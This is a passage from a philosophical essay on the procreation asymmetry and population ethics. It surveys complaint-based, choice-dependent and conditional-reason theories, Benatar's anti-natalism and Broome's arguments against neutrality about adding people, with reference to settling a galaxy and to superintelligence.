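Abelard Podgorski's theory compares options two at a time. People have a complaint against an option if they would be better off in the other option, or if they exist only in this one and have a bad life. People who exist only in this option and have a good life provide an "answer", which reduces the total complaint against it, though never below zero. One option defeats another if it faces less unanswered complaint. For the group at 10, 10 and −1, the happy children's answers total 20, which reduces the unhappy child's complaint of 1 to zero. You may therefore create all three, so the theory allows offsetting. The happy children still give no reason to create the group, because nobody has a complaint if you don't.

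Podgorski needs a further rule for choices among three or more options. One option covers another if it defeats that option and also defeats everything that option defeats. An option is permissible if nothing covers it. Thornley tests the rule with these options:

- Option 1: Amy exists with welfare 100.
- Option 2: Amy exists with welfare 0 and Bobby with welfare 2.
- Option 3: Bobby exists with welfare 1.

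If only options 1 and 2 are available, Amy has a complaint of 100 against option 2, which Bobby's answer reduces to 98. Option 1 faces no complaint, so only option 1 is permissible, as it should be. If option 3 is also available, Bobby has a complaint of 1 against it, because he would have had 2 in option 2, so option 2 defeats option 3. Options 1 and 3 have nobody in common and contain no bad lives, so neither defeats the other. Option 1 therefore no longer defeats everything that option 2 defeats, so it no longer covers option 2, and option 2 becomes permissible.

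Thornley illustrates this by imagining that Amy has the same wonderful life in option 2 but with enough torture at the end to bring her lifetime welfare down to zero. The torture becomes permissible just because you could have made Bobby's life slightly worse. Thornley calls this the problem of impairable-life acceptance, and it arises no matter how much stronger Amy's complaint is than Bobby's. Podgorski had discussed a case with this structure and called such cases tricky, but Thornley reasonably thinks the verdict that the torture is permissible is especially hard to accept for someone who bases morality on complaints.

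The fault may lie in the covering rule rather than in the complaints. Thomas adapts a different rule from voting theory, Markus Schulze's beatpath method, which follows chains of defeats and rates each chain by its narrowest defeat. In its standard form, the method would pick option 1 here, because option 1 beats option 2 by 98, option 2 beats option 3 by 1, and no chain leads back to option 1. So a complaint theorist could probably handle this case with a better rule for combining comparisons, though that rule would need testing on other cases.

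Both of Thornley's cases also depend on someone who exists under two options and is better off in one of them. Hardly anyone in distant generations would exist both with and without superintelligence, so most settlers would have a complaint only if their lives were bad. Thornley's objections are therefore strong evidence against these two theories as complete accounts of how to act, but weaker evidence against their implications for a settled galaxy.

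### Theories that depend on what people actually do

Actualism, which counts only people who actually exist at some time, can explain the asymmetry without favouring complaints over gratitude. It gives equal weight to the happiness and misery of actual people. If you create a miserable person, that person is actual and you have done badly by them, but no actual person misses out if you decline to create a happy one.

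Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025), in *The Parent Trap*, test actualism and its relatives, which they call choice-dependent theories because whether an act is right depends in some way on whether the agent performs it. In their main case, Wilma has a genetic disease that would make any child of hers miserable. There is a cure, but it would cost her a great deal. If she has a child, it will be Pebbles, and her options are:

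| Wilma's choice | Wilma's welfare | Pebbles's welfare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay childless | 10 | – |
| Have Pebbles without the cure | 12 | −1 |
| Take the cure and have Pebbles | 2 | 10 |

If Wilma stays childless, she is the only actual person affected, and she would have been better off with a miserable child, so actualism implies that she acts wrongly. If she has Pebbles without the cure, Pebbles counts too, and the cure would have raised their combined welfare from 11 to 12, so this is also wrong. She acts rightly only if she takes the cure and has the child, although this leaves her eight units worse off than staying childless. Defenders of the asymmetry can hardly accept that a woman must have a happy child, and end up much worse off herself, just because she could have had a miserable one.

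Caspar Hare and Jack Spencer have proposed more refined choice-dependent theories, but Campbell and Kaczmarek show that these also give Wilma no permissible way to stay childless. The result is just as implausible if a third person with nothing to gain or lose makes the choice and Wilma bears the burden, so letting Wilma give her own interests extra weight doesn't solve the problem.

Campbell and Kaczmarek then construct two new versions that do let Wilma stay childless, but these fail on the other half of the asymmetry. Both versions permit her to have a child in unlimited agony if this would make her even slightly better off and her only alternative is to stay childless. Campbell and Kaczmarek leave open whether some other choice-dependent theory could avoid both results.

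Harm minimisation gives the intended answer about Wilma. Total complaints are 2 if she stays childless, 10 if she has Pebbles with the cure and 11 if she has Pebbles without it. Campbell and Kaczmarek accept that this theory, Horton's, Podgorski's and Frick's all capture the asymmetry, but endorse none of them.

### Frick's conditional reasons

In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, Frick (2020) argues that most theories go wrong by treating welfare as something to promote. If the aim is more happiness in the world, adding happy people achieves it just as well as making existing people happier.

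Other values don't seem to work this way. People should treat one another justly, but nobody thinks that they should have children so that there will be more people treating one another justly. Promises are the closest parallel. If you know that you would break a promise, you have a reason not to make it, but knowing that you would keep it gives you no reason to make it. You have a reason to keep a promise only on the condition that you have made one. Frick proposes that reasons to make a person happy are likewise conditional on that person's existence. His argument, which Frick first set out in his dissertation, goes roughly as follows:

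1. It matters that people have welfare only because people themselves matter.
2. A person matters because of their moral status, which rests on properties they have, such as the ability to choose their own ends.
3. Someone who doesn't exist in an outcome has no properties there.
4. So if a possible person never exists, the absence of the happiness they would have had is of no moral concern.
5. If there were a reason to create people just because they would be happy, failing to act on it would be of moral concern.
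6. So there is no such reason.

This is the half of the asymmetry about happy people. The other half looks harder, because a miserable child doesn't exist before you create it either. Frick's solution depends on what exactly you have a reason to do. Compare two statements:

- If you create a person, you have a reason to make sure that their life is worth living.
- You have a reason to make sure that, if you create a person, their life is worth living.

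On the first, the reason appears only once you have created the person, which is too late for it to count against creating them. On the second, which Frick accepts, you already have a reason to keep an if-then statement true. Suppose a child would have an incurable condition and would only suffer. You cannot make its life worth living, so the only way to keep the statement true is not to create the child. Frick therefore concludes that you have a reason not to create it. He relies on a rule of inference adapted from the philosopher Patricia Greenspan: if you have a reason to ensure that you do B if you do A, and you unavoidably won't do B, then you have a reason not to do A.

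For a happy child, the statement is true whether you create the child or create nobody, so it gives you no reason to create the child. As Aaron observes, the asymmetry arises because there are several ways to make an if-then statement true but only one way to make it false. Frick finds the same pattern outside morality. Lacking a working oxygen mask is a reason not to climb Mount Everest, but having one is no reason to climb it.

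Aaron denies that the analogies with promises and justice independently support the asymmetry. They show that some reasons are conditional, but someone who holds the total view can agree about promises and still think that happiness is different, because it is good for the person who has it. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Frick's contrast between reasons about states of affairs and reasons about particular people conflates two distinctions. Frick's argument does seem to have a gap here, because a reason to bring someone into existence could also be a reason to do it for that person's sake, as on Parfit's view that a good life benefits the person who gets it. Frick thinks that such views misunderstand what it is to benefit someone, but the comparison with promises doesn't rule them out.

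### Bykvist and Campbell's criticism

Frick admits that it would beg the question to start from the if-then requirement, or from the similar idea of a standard that people can fail to meet but have no reason to make applicable. Both are already asymmetric. He needs the six-step argument to show independently that happy lives give no reason to create them.

Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider Frick's account more plausible than its predecessors but argue that this independent support is missing. If the absence of a never-created person's happiness doesn't matter because nobody exists to lack it, then the absence of their misery shouldn't matter either, because nobody exists to be spared it. Yet Frick holds that you have a reason not to create a miserable person even if you never create them. So at least one reason concerning a particular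 person doesn't depend on that person's existence. Why can't there be a similar reason to create a happy person? Frick has to say that reasons against misery are unconditional and reasons for happiness are conditional, and Bykvist and Campbell regard this as a further asymmetry that he leaves unexplained.

Frick anticipated part of the problem. He answers that if you create the miserable person, they exist in that outcome and their misery matters there, so you can have a reason to avoid that outcome even in a world where they never exist. But a happy person's happiness also matters in the outcome where you create them. Without a further premise, Frick's answer would also support a reason to create that person.

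Step 5 may supply the premise, since it ties having a reason to whether something would be amiss if you failed to act on it. Something is amiss for someone when you create a miserable person, but nothing is amiss for anyone when you don't create a happy one. This reply would be consistent, but it makes Frick's theory look much more like a complaint theory, because reasons then come only from what has gone wrong for the people in an outcome. A defender of the total view would reject step 5 or insist that something *is* amiss when a good life is missing.

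Bykvist and Campbell also object to the derivation itself. The if-then requirement doesn't imply that you have a reason to create a happy child, but it also doesn't imply that you have no such reason, which is part of the asymmetry. Frick can't simply add that the requirement is the only reason about welfare that applies when people have children, because he needs others. He thinks, for instance, that a pregnant woman has a reason to give her child a very happy life rather than a moderately happy one, and the requirement doesn't imply that she does.

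Even more oddly, you comply with the reason behind the requirement whether you create a happy child or nobody. That reason must be strong, since it explains why creating a miserable child is so wrong. Choosing whether to have a happy child then resembles choosing between two blissful futures, because you have strong reason to do what you do either way. Defenders of the asymmetry thought that nothing favoured creating the child, at least as far as its own welfare goes. Bykvist and Campbell suggest a repair on which the reason is always a reason to do one thing *rather than* another available thing. If you can only create a happy child or nobody, you can't break the requirement, so no such reason applies. The repaired requirement then gives no reason for or against creating the happy child, but it still doesn't imply that there is no reason to create it.

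### Two more recent proposals

In *Well-being, procreative reasons and normative background conditions*, Tamras (2025) instead treats a possible child's welfare as a background condition that determines whether other reasons apply and can make them stronger. The child's welfare is never itself a reason for or against having the child. A couple's wish to raise a family, for example, might be a reason to have a child only if the child's life would be worth living, and a stronger reason if the child would be very happy. If nobody has any other reason to create a happy person, that person's happiness doesn't provide one, as the asymmetry requires.

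The view is weakest on miserable lives. If a child would be miserable, the couple's wish no longer counts in favour of having it, but that doesn't give them a reason against having it. In Pummer's example, pressing a button would create Zeke, who would suffer for sixty years. Without any reason to press it, pressing it would be pointless, but nothing in the view so far makes it wrong. Tamras acknowledges that the view doesn't fully establish a reason against creating miserable lives, and suggests ways of extending it.

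Aaron defends what he calls the Less Bad Theory, on which there are moral reasons to prevent what is bad for people but none to promote what is good for them. This implies both halves of the asymmetry. He counts unfulfilled potential as one of the bad things there is reason to prevent, so that the theory still implies reasons to help people who are already fairly happy. For example, if an accident leaves a child with the mental life of a contented dog, the child suffers a great misfortune, even if the child never notices it. Improving an existing person's life reduces this kind of misfortune.

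Aaron measures potential by what human lives can be like, and he gives more weight to levels of welfare that humans are more likely to reach. He can therefore explain why there is a reason to create a person with a long happy life instead of a different person with a shorter one, which complaint theories can't. Nobody has a complaint if the person with the shorter life is created, but that life falls further short of what a human life can be.

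The drawback is that even very happy lives may contain something bad. Aaron leaves open whether anyone can fully realise human potential. If nobody can, every new person brings some unfulfilled potential into the world, and a theory that gives no weight to the good in their lives seems to imply a reason against creating anyone. The theory would need some way to stop this reason from ruling out having ordinary happy children.

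### Whether any of them explains the asymmetry

None of these theories yields both halves of the asymmetry without an added assumption. Harm minimisation, Horton's theory and Podgorski's yield both, but they assume that a bad life grounds a complaint against creating it, while the good in a life never grounds an objection to leaving it uncreated. Frick's theory needs reasons against misery to apply whether or not the person exists, and reasons for happiness to apply only once the person exists. The assumption is most explicit in Aaron's Less Bad Theory, on which only the bad gives reasons. Actualism treats good and bad alike and fails to deliver what defenders of the asymmetry want. Tamras's proposal, as it stands, secures only the half about happy people.

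An added assumption doesn't make a theory false, and the total view also has to assume that new happy lives count. Several of these theories show that someone who believes in the asymmetry can apply it to a wide range of choices. But if someone thinks a happy life is worth creating for its own sake, these theories give them little reason to adopt the asymmetry. Whether the absence of 10³⁸ happy settlers is a loss still depends mostly on whether the asymmetry seems true to begin with.

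## Benatar's argument that coming into existence is always a harm

Like other defenders of the procreation asymmetry, the philosopher David Benatar accepts that nobody has a duty to create happy people. Unlike them, Benatar (2006) argues in *Better Never to Have Been* that coming into existence is always a serious harm, that having children is always wrong (a view called anti-natalism), and that it would be better if people stopped having children and humanity died out. If he is right, settling the stars would harm every settler whose life contained any pain, however happy they were.

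### From the table to the conclusion

Benatar's main argument rests on four claims, in which pain and pleasure stand for harms and benefits of every kind:

| | If the person exists | If the person never exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pain | Its presence is bad | Its absence is good |
| Pleasure | Its presence is good | Its absence is not bad |

The absence of pain is supposed to be good even though nobody is there to enjoy it. The absence of pleasure would be bad only if somebody existed who missed out on it. In *Every Conceivable Harm*, a 2012 reply to his critics, Benatar explains that he means both entries in the right-hand column as comparisons. The absence of pain is better than the pain the person would have had, while the absence of pleasure is no worse than the pleasure they would have had. His conclusion then takes a few steps:

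1. As far as pain goes, never existing is better for the person than existing.
2. As far as pleasure goes, existing is not better for the person than never existing.
3. If one option is better in some respect and the other is better in none, the option with the advantage is better overall.
4. So never existing is better for anyone whose life would contain some pain.

Benatar's argument implies that coming into existence is a harm even when the pleasure in a life far outweighs the pain. The philosopher David Boonin imagines a Lucky Child whose life would contain a million units of pleasure and only 100 of pain. On the total view, creating the child is a gain of 999,900 units. For Benatar, the pleasure gives existence no advantage over never existing and the pain is a disadvantage, so creating the child harms it. His only exception is a life with nothing bad in it, which he says is "neither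 a harm nor a benefit" (cited in Mogensen 2021, *Do not go gentle*).

The procreation asymmetry doesn't imply that creating the Lucky Child is wrong, because the child's life as a whole is far above zero. Benatar separates the good from the bad within a single life before subtracting one from the other, and Mogensen describes Benatar's argument as resting on a version of the asymmetry within one person's life. On the harm minimisation view, two happy children can't make up for a third child's misery. Benatar denies that even a child's own happiness can make up for its pain, which is harder to accept because the same person experiences both.

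Benatar asks what is better for the person, not for the world. His argument therefore leaves open whether a happy life makes the world better, as Draper (2023) points out in *Benatar and Beyond*. Someone who thinks it does could accept the whole table and still see great value in a settled galaxy.

### The judgements meant to support the table

Benatar defends the table mainly by arguing that it is the best explanation of four other judgements, which he takes to be widely shared:

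- People have a duty not to create someone who would be miserable, but no duty to create someone who would be happy.
- It is odd to have a child for that child's own sake, but not odd to decide against having a child because it would suffer.
- Parents can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that they created it. Nobody can regret, for the sake of a happy child who never existed, that they failed to create it.
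- People are rightly sad about suffering in distant places, but they need not mourn the happy people missing from uninhabited islands and planets.

The judgement about distant places bears on the astronomical waste argument, since the people who would have settled a galaxy that humanity never reaches are happy people missing from uninhabited planets. Benatar also imagines "shmersons", beings who would get a lot of pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears. He finds it bizarre to think that things are worse because there are no shmersons. The example is probably persuasive partly because the pleasure is silly, and people might react differently to the absence of beings who loved one another and made great music.

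The philosopher David Spurrett doubts that the judgement about duties is widely shared, because many religious people and nationalists believe in a duty to have children. Benatar replies that they would be having children for the sake of God or the nation, and that almost all philosophers who have written about future people accept the judgement. That answers Spurrett, but Spears's surveys and McMahan's change of mind are a bigger problem for Benatar. Chappell's example of the distant colony also counts against the judgement about uninhabited planets, at least for anyone who agrees there is good reason to let the colony appear.

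Other critics accept most of the judgements but explain them differently. Thaddeus Metz proposes that it is permissible to start a life if and only if the life would be worth continuing. Benatar objects that this only restates the judgement about duties and doesn't explain the one about distant places. Rivka Weinberg holds that only people who exist at some time have interests, so creating a miserable person sets back someone's interests, but failing to create a happy person sets back nobody's. Benatar answers that she considers only violations of the two supposed duties. Fulfilling a duty to create a happy person would benefit someone, whereas fulfilling a duty not to create a miserable one would benefit nobody. This is a fair objection, and it also applies to the complaint theories. But in his own table he just states that absent pain counts and absent pleasure doesn't, which seems nearly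 as close to a restatement as Metz's principle.

Elizabeth Harman suggests that we have stronger reasons to avoid causing suffering than to cause good experiences. Draper replies that this doesn't explain why it matters so much more to give an existing person extra decades of happiness than to create a new person who would have them. Benatar's table does explain it, because only the existing person would be deprived of the happiness. McMahan's ranking of reasons also explains it, but without implying that creating a happy person harms them.

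### Whether the entries in the table are consistent

Critics have long asked how the absence of pain can be good for someone who never exists. Benatar answers by comparing the two possibilities according to the interests of the person who exists in one of them, in a 2013 reply quoted in Piller (2022), *Benatar’s Anti-Natalism*. Zeke, who would suffer for sixty years, would have an interest in avoiding that suffering, so never existing is better according to his interests. But Harman points out that a happy person would have an interest in their pleasures. By the same test, the absence of those pleasures is bad.

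Benatar accepts that one can say this without contradiction, but he rejects it because the table would then no longer explain the four judgements. If someone doubts those judgements, or explains them in another way, his reply gives them no reason to treat absent pleasure differently from absent pain.

Piller argues that the table looks plausible only because Benatar changes the standard of comparison between rows. Suppose a family with two children loses its house in a fire. The fire isn't bad for a third child the parents never had, because nothing is good or bad for someone who doesn't exist. By that standard, absent pleasure isn't bad for a person who never exists, but absent pain isn't good for them either. To call the absence of pain good, Benatar has to judge it from the standpoint of a person who exists, and from that standpoint the absence of pleasure is bad.

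Piller adds that if switching standpoints were legitimate, anyone could run the argument in reverse. The pleasures in a life are an advantage from the standpoint of existence, and its pains are no disadvantage from the standpoint of never existing. Any life with a moment of pleasure would therefore be a benefit, even if the rest were agony. Nobody should accept that conclusion, and it is hard to see how Benatar could block it without assuming from the start that pain and pleasure differ in the way the table sets out.

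A more common objection is that the sizes of the goods and harms must matter. If the Lucky Child's pleasure has a value of 1,000,000 and its pain −100, while the absence of that pain has a value of +100 and the absence of the pleasure zero, then existing scores 999,900 and never existing scores 100. Benatar replies that the zero is a mistake, since it makes pleasure an advantage over its absence, and in his table it isn't one. He compares two people, Sick and Healthy. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly, while Healthy recovers slowly but never falls ill. The ability to recover quickly is good for Sick, but it doesn't make Sick better off than Healthy in any way.

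Skott Brill objects that recovering quickly is useful only as a means to being well, whereas pleasure is good in itself. Benatar says the analogy only illustrates a claim he has established on other grounds. Piller agrees with him that the scores misrepresent his view, because "not bad" in the table means "not worse than the pleasure" and can't be replaced by a zero. So the arithmetic alone doesn't refute Benatar. A critic has to show that the absence of pleasure is worse than the pleasure, or that his conclusion doesn't follow even if it isn't.

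### Whether the conclusion follows from the table

Mogensen grants the table for the sake of argument and attacks the step from it to the conclusion. He imagines a possible person, Davina, who could live through two periods. These are her levels of welfare in each:

| | First period | Second period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Davina never exists | – | – |
| Painless life | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed life | 5 | −1 |

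Benatar's argument implies that never existing is better for Davina than the mixed life, because of the suffering in the second period. Mogensen shows that this conflicts with something else Benatar believes:

1. The painless life is no worse for Davina than never existing, as Benatar explicitly says.
2. The mixed life is better for her than the painless life. She gains four units in the first period and loses only two in the second.
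3. If never existing were better than the mixed life, it would also be better than the painless life, since the mixed life is better than the painless one.
4. This contradicts step 1, so never existing is not better for Davina than the mixed life.

Mogensen traces the error to Benatar's assumption, known as the decomposition principle, that something bad plus something neutral must be bad overall. Existing may be worse for Davina in one respect and better in none, yet not be worse for her overall.

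Benatar could deny step 2, but he would then have to say that the mixed life is no better than the painless one, even if the suffering were a brief headache and the happiness in the first period were a thousand times greater. He might instead doubt that a painless life at such a low level is possible. Draper reports that Benatar makes a similar argument about painless lives that are barely worth living. If they are long, they must contain tedium, and if they are short, their shortness is itself bad. Draper is unconvinced, since hypothetical beings could spend much of their lives feeling neither pleasure nor pain. The reply wouldn't help against Mogensen anyway, because his argument works just as well if the painless life is wonderful and the mixed life is even better.

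Benatar's claim that we should be indifferent between a painless life and never existing also has a problem. Brown (2013), in *Reply to Benatar*, imagines that Jemima could have a painless life with some pleasure or one with more. If each life is exactly as good for her as never existing, the two lives must be equally good, yet the one with more pleasure is surely better. To avoid this, Benatar could say that a painless life and never existing are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

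Draper thinks the same is true of happy lives with some pain in them. On her view, a person's pain is bad whether or not the person ever exists, but their pleasure has value only if they exist at some time. Suppose that Jane would have a very happy life with some pain in it. Her life is better than never existing by the standards that apply if she exists, but worse by the standards that apply if she never exists, because her pleasure then has no value. Neither set of standards has priority, so the two outcomes are incomparable. If Jane's life would be miserable, it would be better by both sets of standards for her never to exist. Draper can therefore keep Benatar's table and the procreation asymmetry while rejecting anti-natalism. She admits that the difference between pain and pleasure is itself "extremely puzzling", so her account doesn't justify the asymmetry, but it shows that someone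 can accept the table without thinking that the Lucky Child's parents harmed it.

### Whether lives are worse than people think

The argument from the table is meant to show that existing is a harm, but not how great a harm it is. A life with a single mild headache would be only slightly worse than never existing. To argue that the harm is large, Benatar uses another argument, about the quality of human life, which he thinks also works independently. It has three parts.

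Benatar first argues that people judge their own lives too favourably. They remember good experiences more readily than bad ones, they adapt to misfortune, and they compare themselves with others, so they hardly notice troubles that everybody shares. He then describes how much is bad in ordinary lives, citing a report that more than 116 million Americans had pain lasting weeks to years and a World Health Organization estimate that tens of millions of patients suffer moderate to severe pain each year without adequate treatment. Finally, he argues that even if many lives are good, parents play a kind of Russian roulette in which the child bears the risk without agreeing to it.

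Brooke Alan Trisel objected that much of the psychological evidence comes from American students. Benatar points to similar findings among children and mill workers, and to studies outside the United States. Saul Smilansky argued that people report more happiness in societies where we would expect them to be happier, which suggests that their reports are fairly accurate. Benatar replies that people everywhere could overestimate their welfare and still report more of it where conditions are better. That is true, but evidence of a bias doesn't show that people overestimate their welfare by so much that most lives are actually below zero.

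Benatar compares human lives with a perfect life to show that they go badly. Human beings live for less than a century, understand little and are often frustrated. Trisel thinks we should judge lives by what the laws of nature allow, but Benatar sees no reason to stop short of the best life that is logically possible. He compares this with marking essays out of 100, where a teacher can still choose a lower pass mark. But a mark of 70 doesn't mean an essay has failed, and the disagreement is about where to set the pass mark for starting a life. Benatar suggests that only a perfect life would be no harm at all to start, but there is little reason to set the pass mark that high without the argument from the table. The argument about risk doesn't need such a high standard and is probably the hardest part of his case to dismiss.

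Much of this evidence would not apply to minds designed without the capacity to suffer, which would have no chronic pain or kidney stones and perhaps none of the human biases. Gould (2021), in *Future minds and a new challenge to anti-natalism*, argues that minds relevantly different from ours pose a problem for Benatar because his argument concerns human-like minds. Gould also argues that humanity may be obliged to survive at least until such successors exist. By Benatar's account, creating a mind with nothing bad in its life would not harm it, but the table still gives no reason to create it for its own sake.

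Removing pain might not satisfy Benatar, because he also counts frustration and death as harms. A painless mind that failed at what it cared about, or that eventually ceased to exist, could still have something bad in its life. Draper objects to a related claim of his, arguing that a shortened life only lacks further goods, which is different from containing something bad. If she is right, a finite but painless life could meet his condition.

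It would also be hard to tell whether the engineering had worked. Benatar distrusts what people say about how well their lives are going, and designers could build a mind that reported constant bliss whatever it felt. His doubts about self-assessment would then be a good reason for caution, although they wouldn't show that such minds suffer.

### Starting a life and continuing one

Benatar holds that the phrase "a life worth living" conflates whether a life is worth starting with whether it is worth continuing. In his example, being born without a limb makes a life not worth starting, but clearly doesn't make it not worth continuing. Someone who exists usually has a strong interest in going on, which only very serious harms can outweigh, so Benatar does not think that existing people would generally be better off dead. A merely possible person has no interest in beginning to exist, so there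 is no such interest to weigh against even a moderate harm. Janaway, in *Schopenhauer and anti natalism*, likewise stresses that Benatar is comparing existing with never existing, rather than with ceasing to exist.

The table allows for this difference because it lists absent pleasure as bad when somebody misses out on it. McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett (2012), in *Better No Longer to Be*, argue that Benatar's view nevertheless implies pro-mortalism, on which ceasing to exist is always or almost always better than continuing to exist. They reason that a dead person isn't there to miss anything either. Benatar answers that death deprives the person who lived before it of the good things they would otherwise have had.

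The ancient Epicureans denied that death can deprive or harm anyone, and Benatar doesn't claim to have refuted them. But if they were right, being killed would harm no one, and everyone would have to accept that, including people who think being born is a great benefit. Benatar therefore reasonably denies that his view about birth by itself leads to pro-mortalism.

Belshaw argues that if the pain in a life is a reason not to start it, pain that still lies ahead should also be a reason to end it. Benatar can agree but insist that the interest in continuing usually outweighs that reason. This is harder to maintain alongside his claim that lives are very bad, since death can't deprive people of much if most of what lies ahead is bad. Benatar replies that a life can be worse than its owner thinks and still be good enough to continue, and that the worst of it may not come until much later. Leak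 (2026), in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, finds another account of why death is bad in Benatar's work, which is that it annihilates the person. That account doesn't require the years ahead to be good, so it fits his pessimism better than the deprivation account does.

### Building a vast future and extending present lives

Visser (2018) uses Benatar's arguments to make a case against colonising space. If every life in a settled supercluster contained some pain, humanity would harm all of Bostrom's 10³⁸ people per century by creating them. Making the settlers happier would not change this unless it removed everything bad from their lives. Draper shows how extreme the view is by imagining a world that contains only Adam and Eve, whose lives are blissful. On Benatar's view, adding people with even more blissful lives would make things worse.

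Forgoing superintelligence would prevent most of these supposed harms, but Benatar's argument also counts against the alternative, because the 10¹⁷ people who might live on Earth over the next billion years would have pain in their lives too. Roberts (2025) writes in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* that antinatalism ranks extinction above the long survival of humanity even if all the additional people would be happy and would make nobody else worse off. Benatar has in mind extinction that happens because people stop having children. A superintelligence that killed everyone would prevent future births but inflict the harm of death on about eight billion people, and his argument doesn't settle how to weigh one against the other.

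If Mogensen's objection succeeds, the table gives no reason to think that creating settlers with good lives would harm them, though creating settlers with miserable lives would still do so. Someone who accepts the table would still deny that the settlers' absence is bad for them, much as defenders of the procreation asymmetry do.

Benatar's objection to starting lives would not apply if superintelligence gave more healthy years to people who are already alive, since they have an interest in continuing to live. *Can anti-natalists oppose human extinction?* (Torres, 2020) describes a position on which a final generation uses life-extension technology to live indefinitely, so that humanity survives without anyone having children. An anti-natalist could therefore welcome superintelligence as a way of keeping present people alive and well, while opposing its use to create anyone new. Copying a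 person's mind into a computer would be a difficult case, because it extends a life only if the copy is the same person, and otherwise starts a new one.

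## Whether adding happy people can be neutral

Someone who rejects Benatar's conclusion may still think that a happy person's existence adds nothing to the value of the world. Public policy seems to depend on this kind of neutrality. In *Should We Value Population?* (2005), the philosopher John Broome gives the example of road safety. A person who survives because a road is safer may go on to have children, who may have children of their own. None of these descendants would otherwise have existed, and over the centuries they will together have far more welfare than the road gave to the people it saved. Yet economists who estimate the value of safer roads leave the descendants out. Broome knew of only one exception, a purely theoretical paper.

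A shortage of land and food doesn't explain the omission, because people saved by safer roads use up resources too, and nobody treats that as a reason to leave roads dangerous. Broome thinks it happens because people regard adding a person as neither good nor bad in itself, as long as the quality of the person's life would fall within some wide range between bad and extremely good. He shares this intuition but argues that it is false.

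### Why neutral cannot mean equally good

On the simplest interpretation of neutrality, a world with an extra happy person is exactly as good as the same world without them. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, illustrates Broome's argument against this with two people: Afryea, who exists in every outcome, and Beom-seok, who may never exist. Mogensen compares (5, –), the outcome in which Afryea has welfare 5 and Beom-seok doesn't exist, with (5, 5) and (5, 6).

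If adding Beom-seok leaves the world exactly as good as before, then (5, 5) is as good as (5, –), and so is (5, 6). That would make (5, 5) and (5, 6) equally good. But the same two people exist in both, and (5, 6) is better for Beom-seok and no worse for Afryea, so it is surely better.

It follows that at most one level of welfare can be neutral in this sense. If adding a life at level 5 makes no difference, adding one at level 6 is an improvement and adding one at level 4 makes things worse. Philosophers call a theory that sets this level at some positive number c a critical-level theory:

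V(X) = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (w_N − c)

With c = 0, the formula gives the total view. With c = 10, a galaxy full of people at level 8 would be worse than an empty one, even though all their lives would be worth living.

### Greedy neutrality

Broome then considers a more promising interpretation, on which the two worlds are incomparable. He borrows an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between staying in France with a mother who desperately needed him and escaping to Britain to join the Free French Forces. Plausibly, neither option was better. But they weren't exactly equal, because then slightly better food in Britain would have settled the matter.

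If neutrality means incomparability, the first problem disappears. Both (5, 5) and (5, 6) can be incomparable with (5, –) even though (5, 6) is better than (5, 5). But a new problem arises when adding a person comes with a cost to someone else:

1. (5, 1) is not worse than (5, –), because it differs only by the addition of a person with a life worth living.
2. (4, 4) is better than (5, 1). The same people exist in both, and (4, 4) has a higher total and shares it equally.
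3. If (5, –) were better than (4, 4), it would also be better than (5, 1), which contradicts step 1.
4. So (5, –) is not better than (4, 4).

The move from (5, –) to (4, 4) takes a unit of welfare from Afryea, which is bad, and brings Beom-seok into existence, which is supposed to be neutral. Most people would expect the result to be worse overall, as the decomposition principle behind Benatar's argument implies. Broome calls neutrality "greedy" when it violates this principle, because adding people can then "swallow up bad things and neutralize them". In his version of the case, a man lives for eighty years in the first outcome and only sixty in the last, yet the last is not worse.

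It is hard to keep neutrality and avoid this result. Someone who rejects step 2 has to deny that it is better for Beom-seok to gain three units, from a much lower starting point, than for Afryea to keep one. Almost nobody would deny this if both people were going to exist anyway.

Any incomparability involves some greediness. Better food in Britain would be an improvement, yet it wouldn't make going to Britain better than staying. Broome objects mainly to the scale of the greediness. He estimates that global warming will kill hundreds of thousands of people a year, and tens of millions in total. It will also change how many people ever live, because those it kills would have had descendants and because mass migration affects birth rates. The more two populations differ, the more likely they are to be incomparable. Broome concludes that if changes in population are neutral and greedy, global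 warming is probably not bad. The same would go for a new tax or a school reform, since these also affect how many children people have. Broome finds this absurd and gives up neutrality as a claim about goodness.

His alternative is uncomfortable too. If adding people is nearly always either good or bad, a policy's effects on population may matter more than anything else it does, and Broome admits that he then can't be sure global warming is bad. He considers giving less weight to welfare the later it occurs, but this would make the deaths of thousands in Caesar's Gallic Wars much worse than the deaths of millions in the Second World War. Giving up neutrality also doesn't establish Bostrom's premise that each happy settler makes the world better. Frick (2017) notes in *On the survival of humanity* that Broome doesn't claim to know which level of welfare is neutral. Broome leans towards thinking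 that extinction would be bad because of the lives it prevents, but says much more work is needed before anyone can be sure.

Several philosophers would rather accept greediness than give up neutrality. Wlodek Rabinowicz suggests in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009) that neutrality survives Broome's criticisms if we interpret it correctly. Frick argued in 2017 that defenders of neutrality don't need to guarantee that it won't be greedy. He thinks the two worlds are on a par, Ruth Chang's term for a fourth way two things can compare, besides better, worse and equal. He also doesn't claim that populations of different sizes are always incomparable, so he can still count some changes as bad. He doesn't say which ones, so it is difficult to tell whether he avoids Broome's conclusion about global warming.

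### Whether the asymmetry favours extinction

Richard Sikora and Nils Holtug have argued that the procreation asymmetry makes extinction desirable. Holtug imagines the last few people on Earth deciding whether to have children. Among the billions of people who would follow, a few would surely be miserable. Under the asymmetry, their misery would count against creating them, while "the happiness of the rest would count for nothing". It would therefore be better to let humanity die out, even though almost everyone's life would go well.

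Mogensen replies that this argument also relies on the decomposition principle. The miserable lives are bad and the happy lives are neutral, but it doesn't follow that adding both is bad. Anyone who accepts the asymmetry has to accept neutrality about happy lives, and so already has a strong reason to reject the principle. To show this directly, he introduces a third person, Csaba, in a case adapted from Tomi Francis:

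| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody added | 5 | – | – |
| Two modest lives added | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One miserable and one happy life added | 5 | −1 | 5 |

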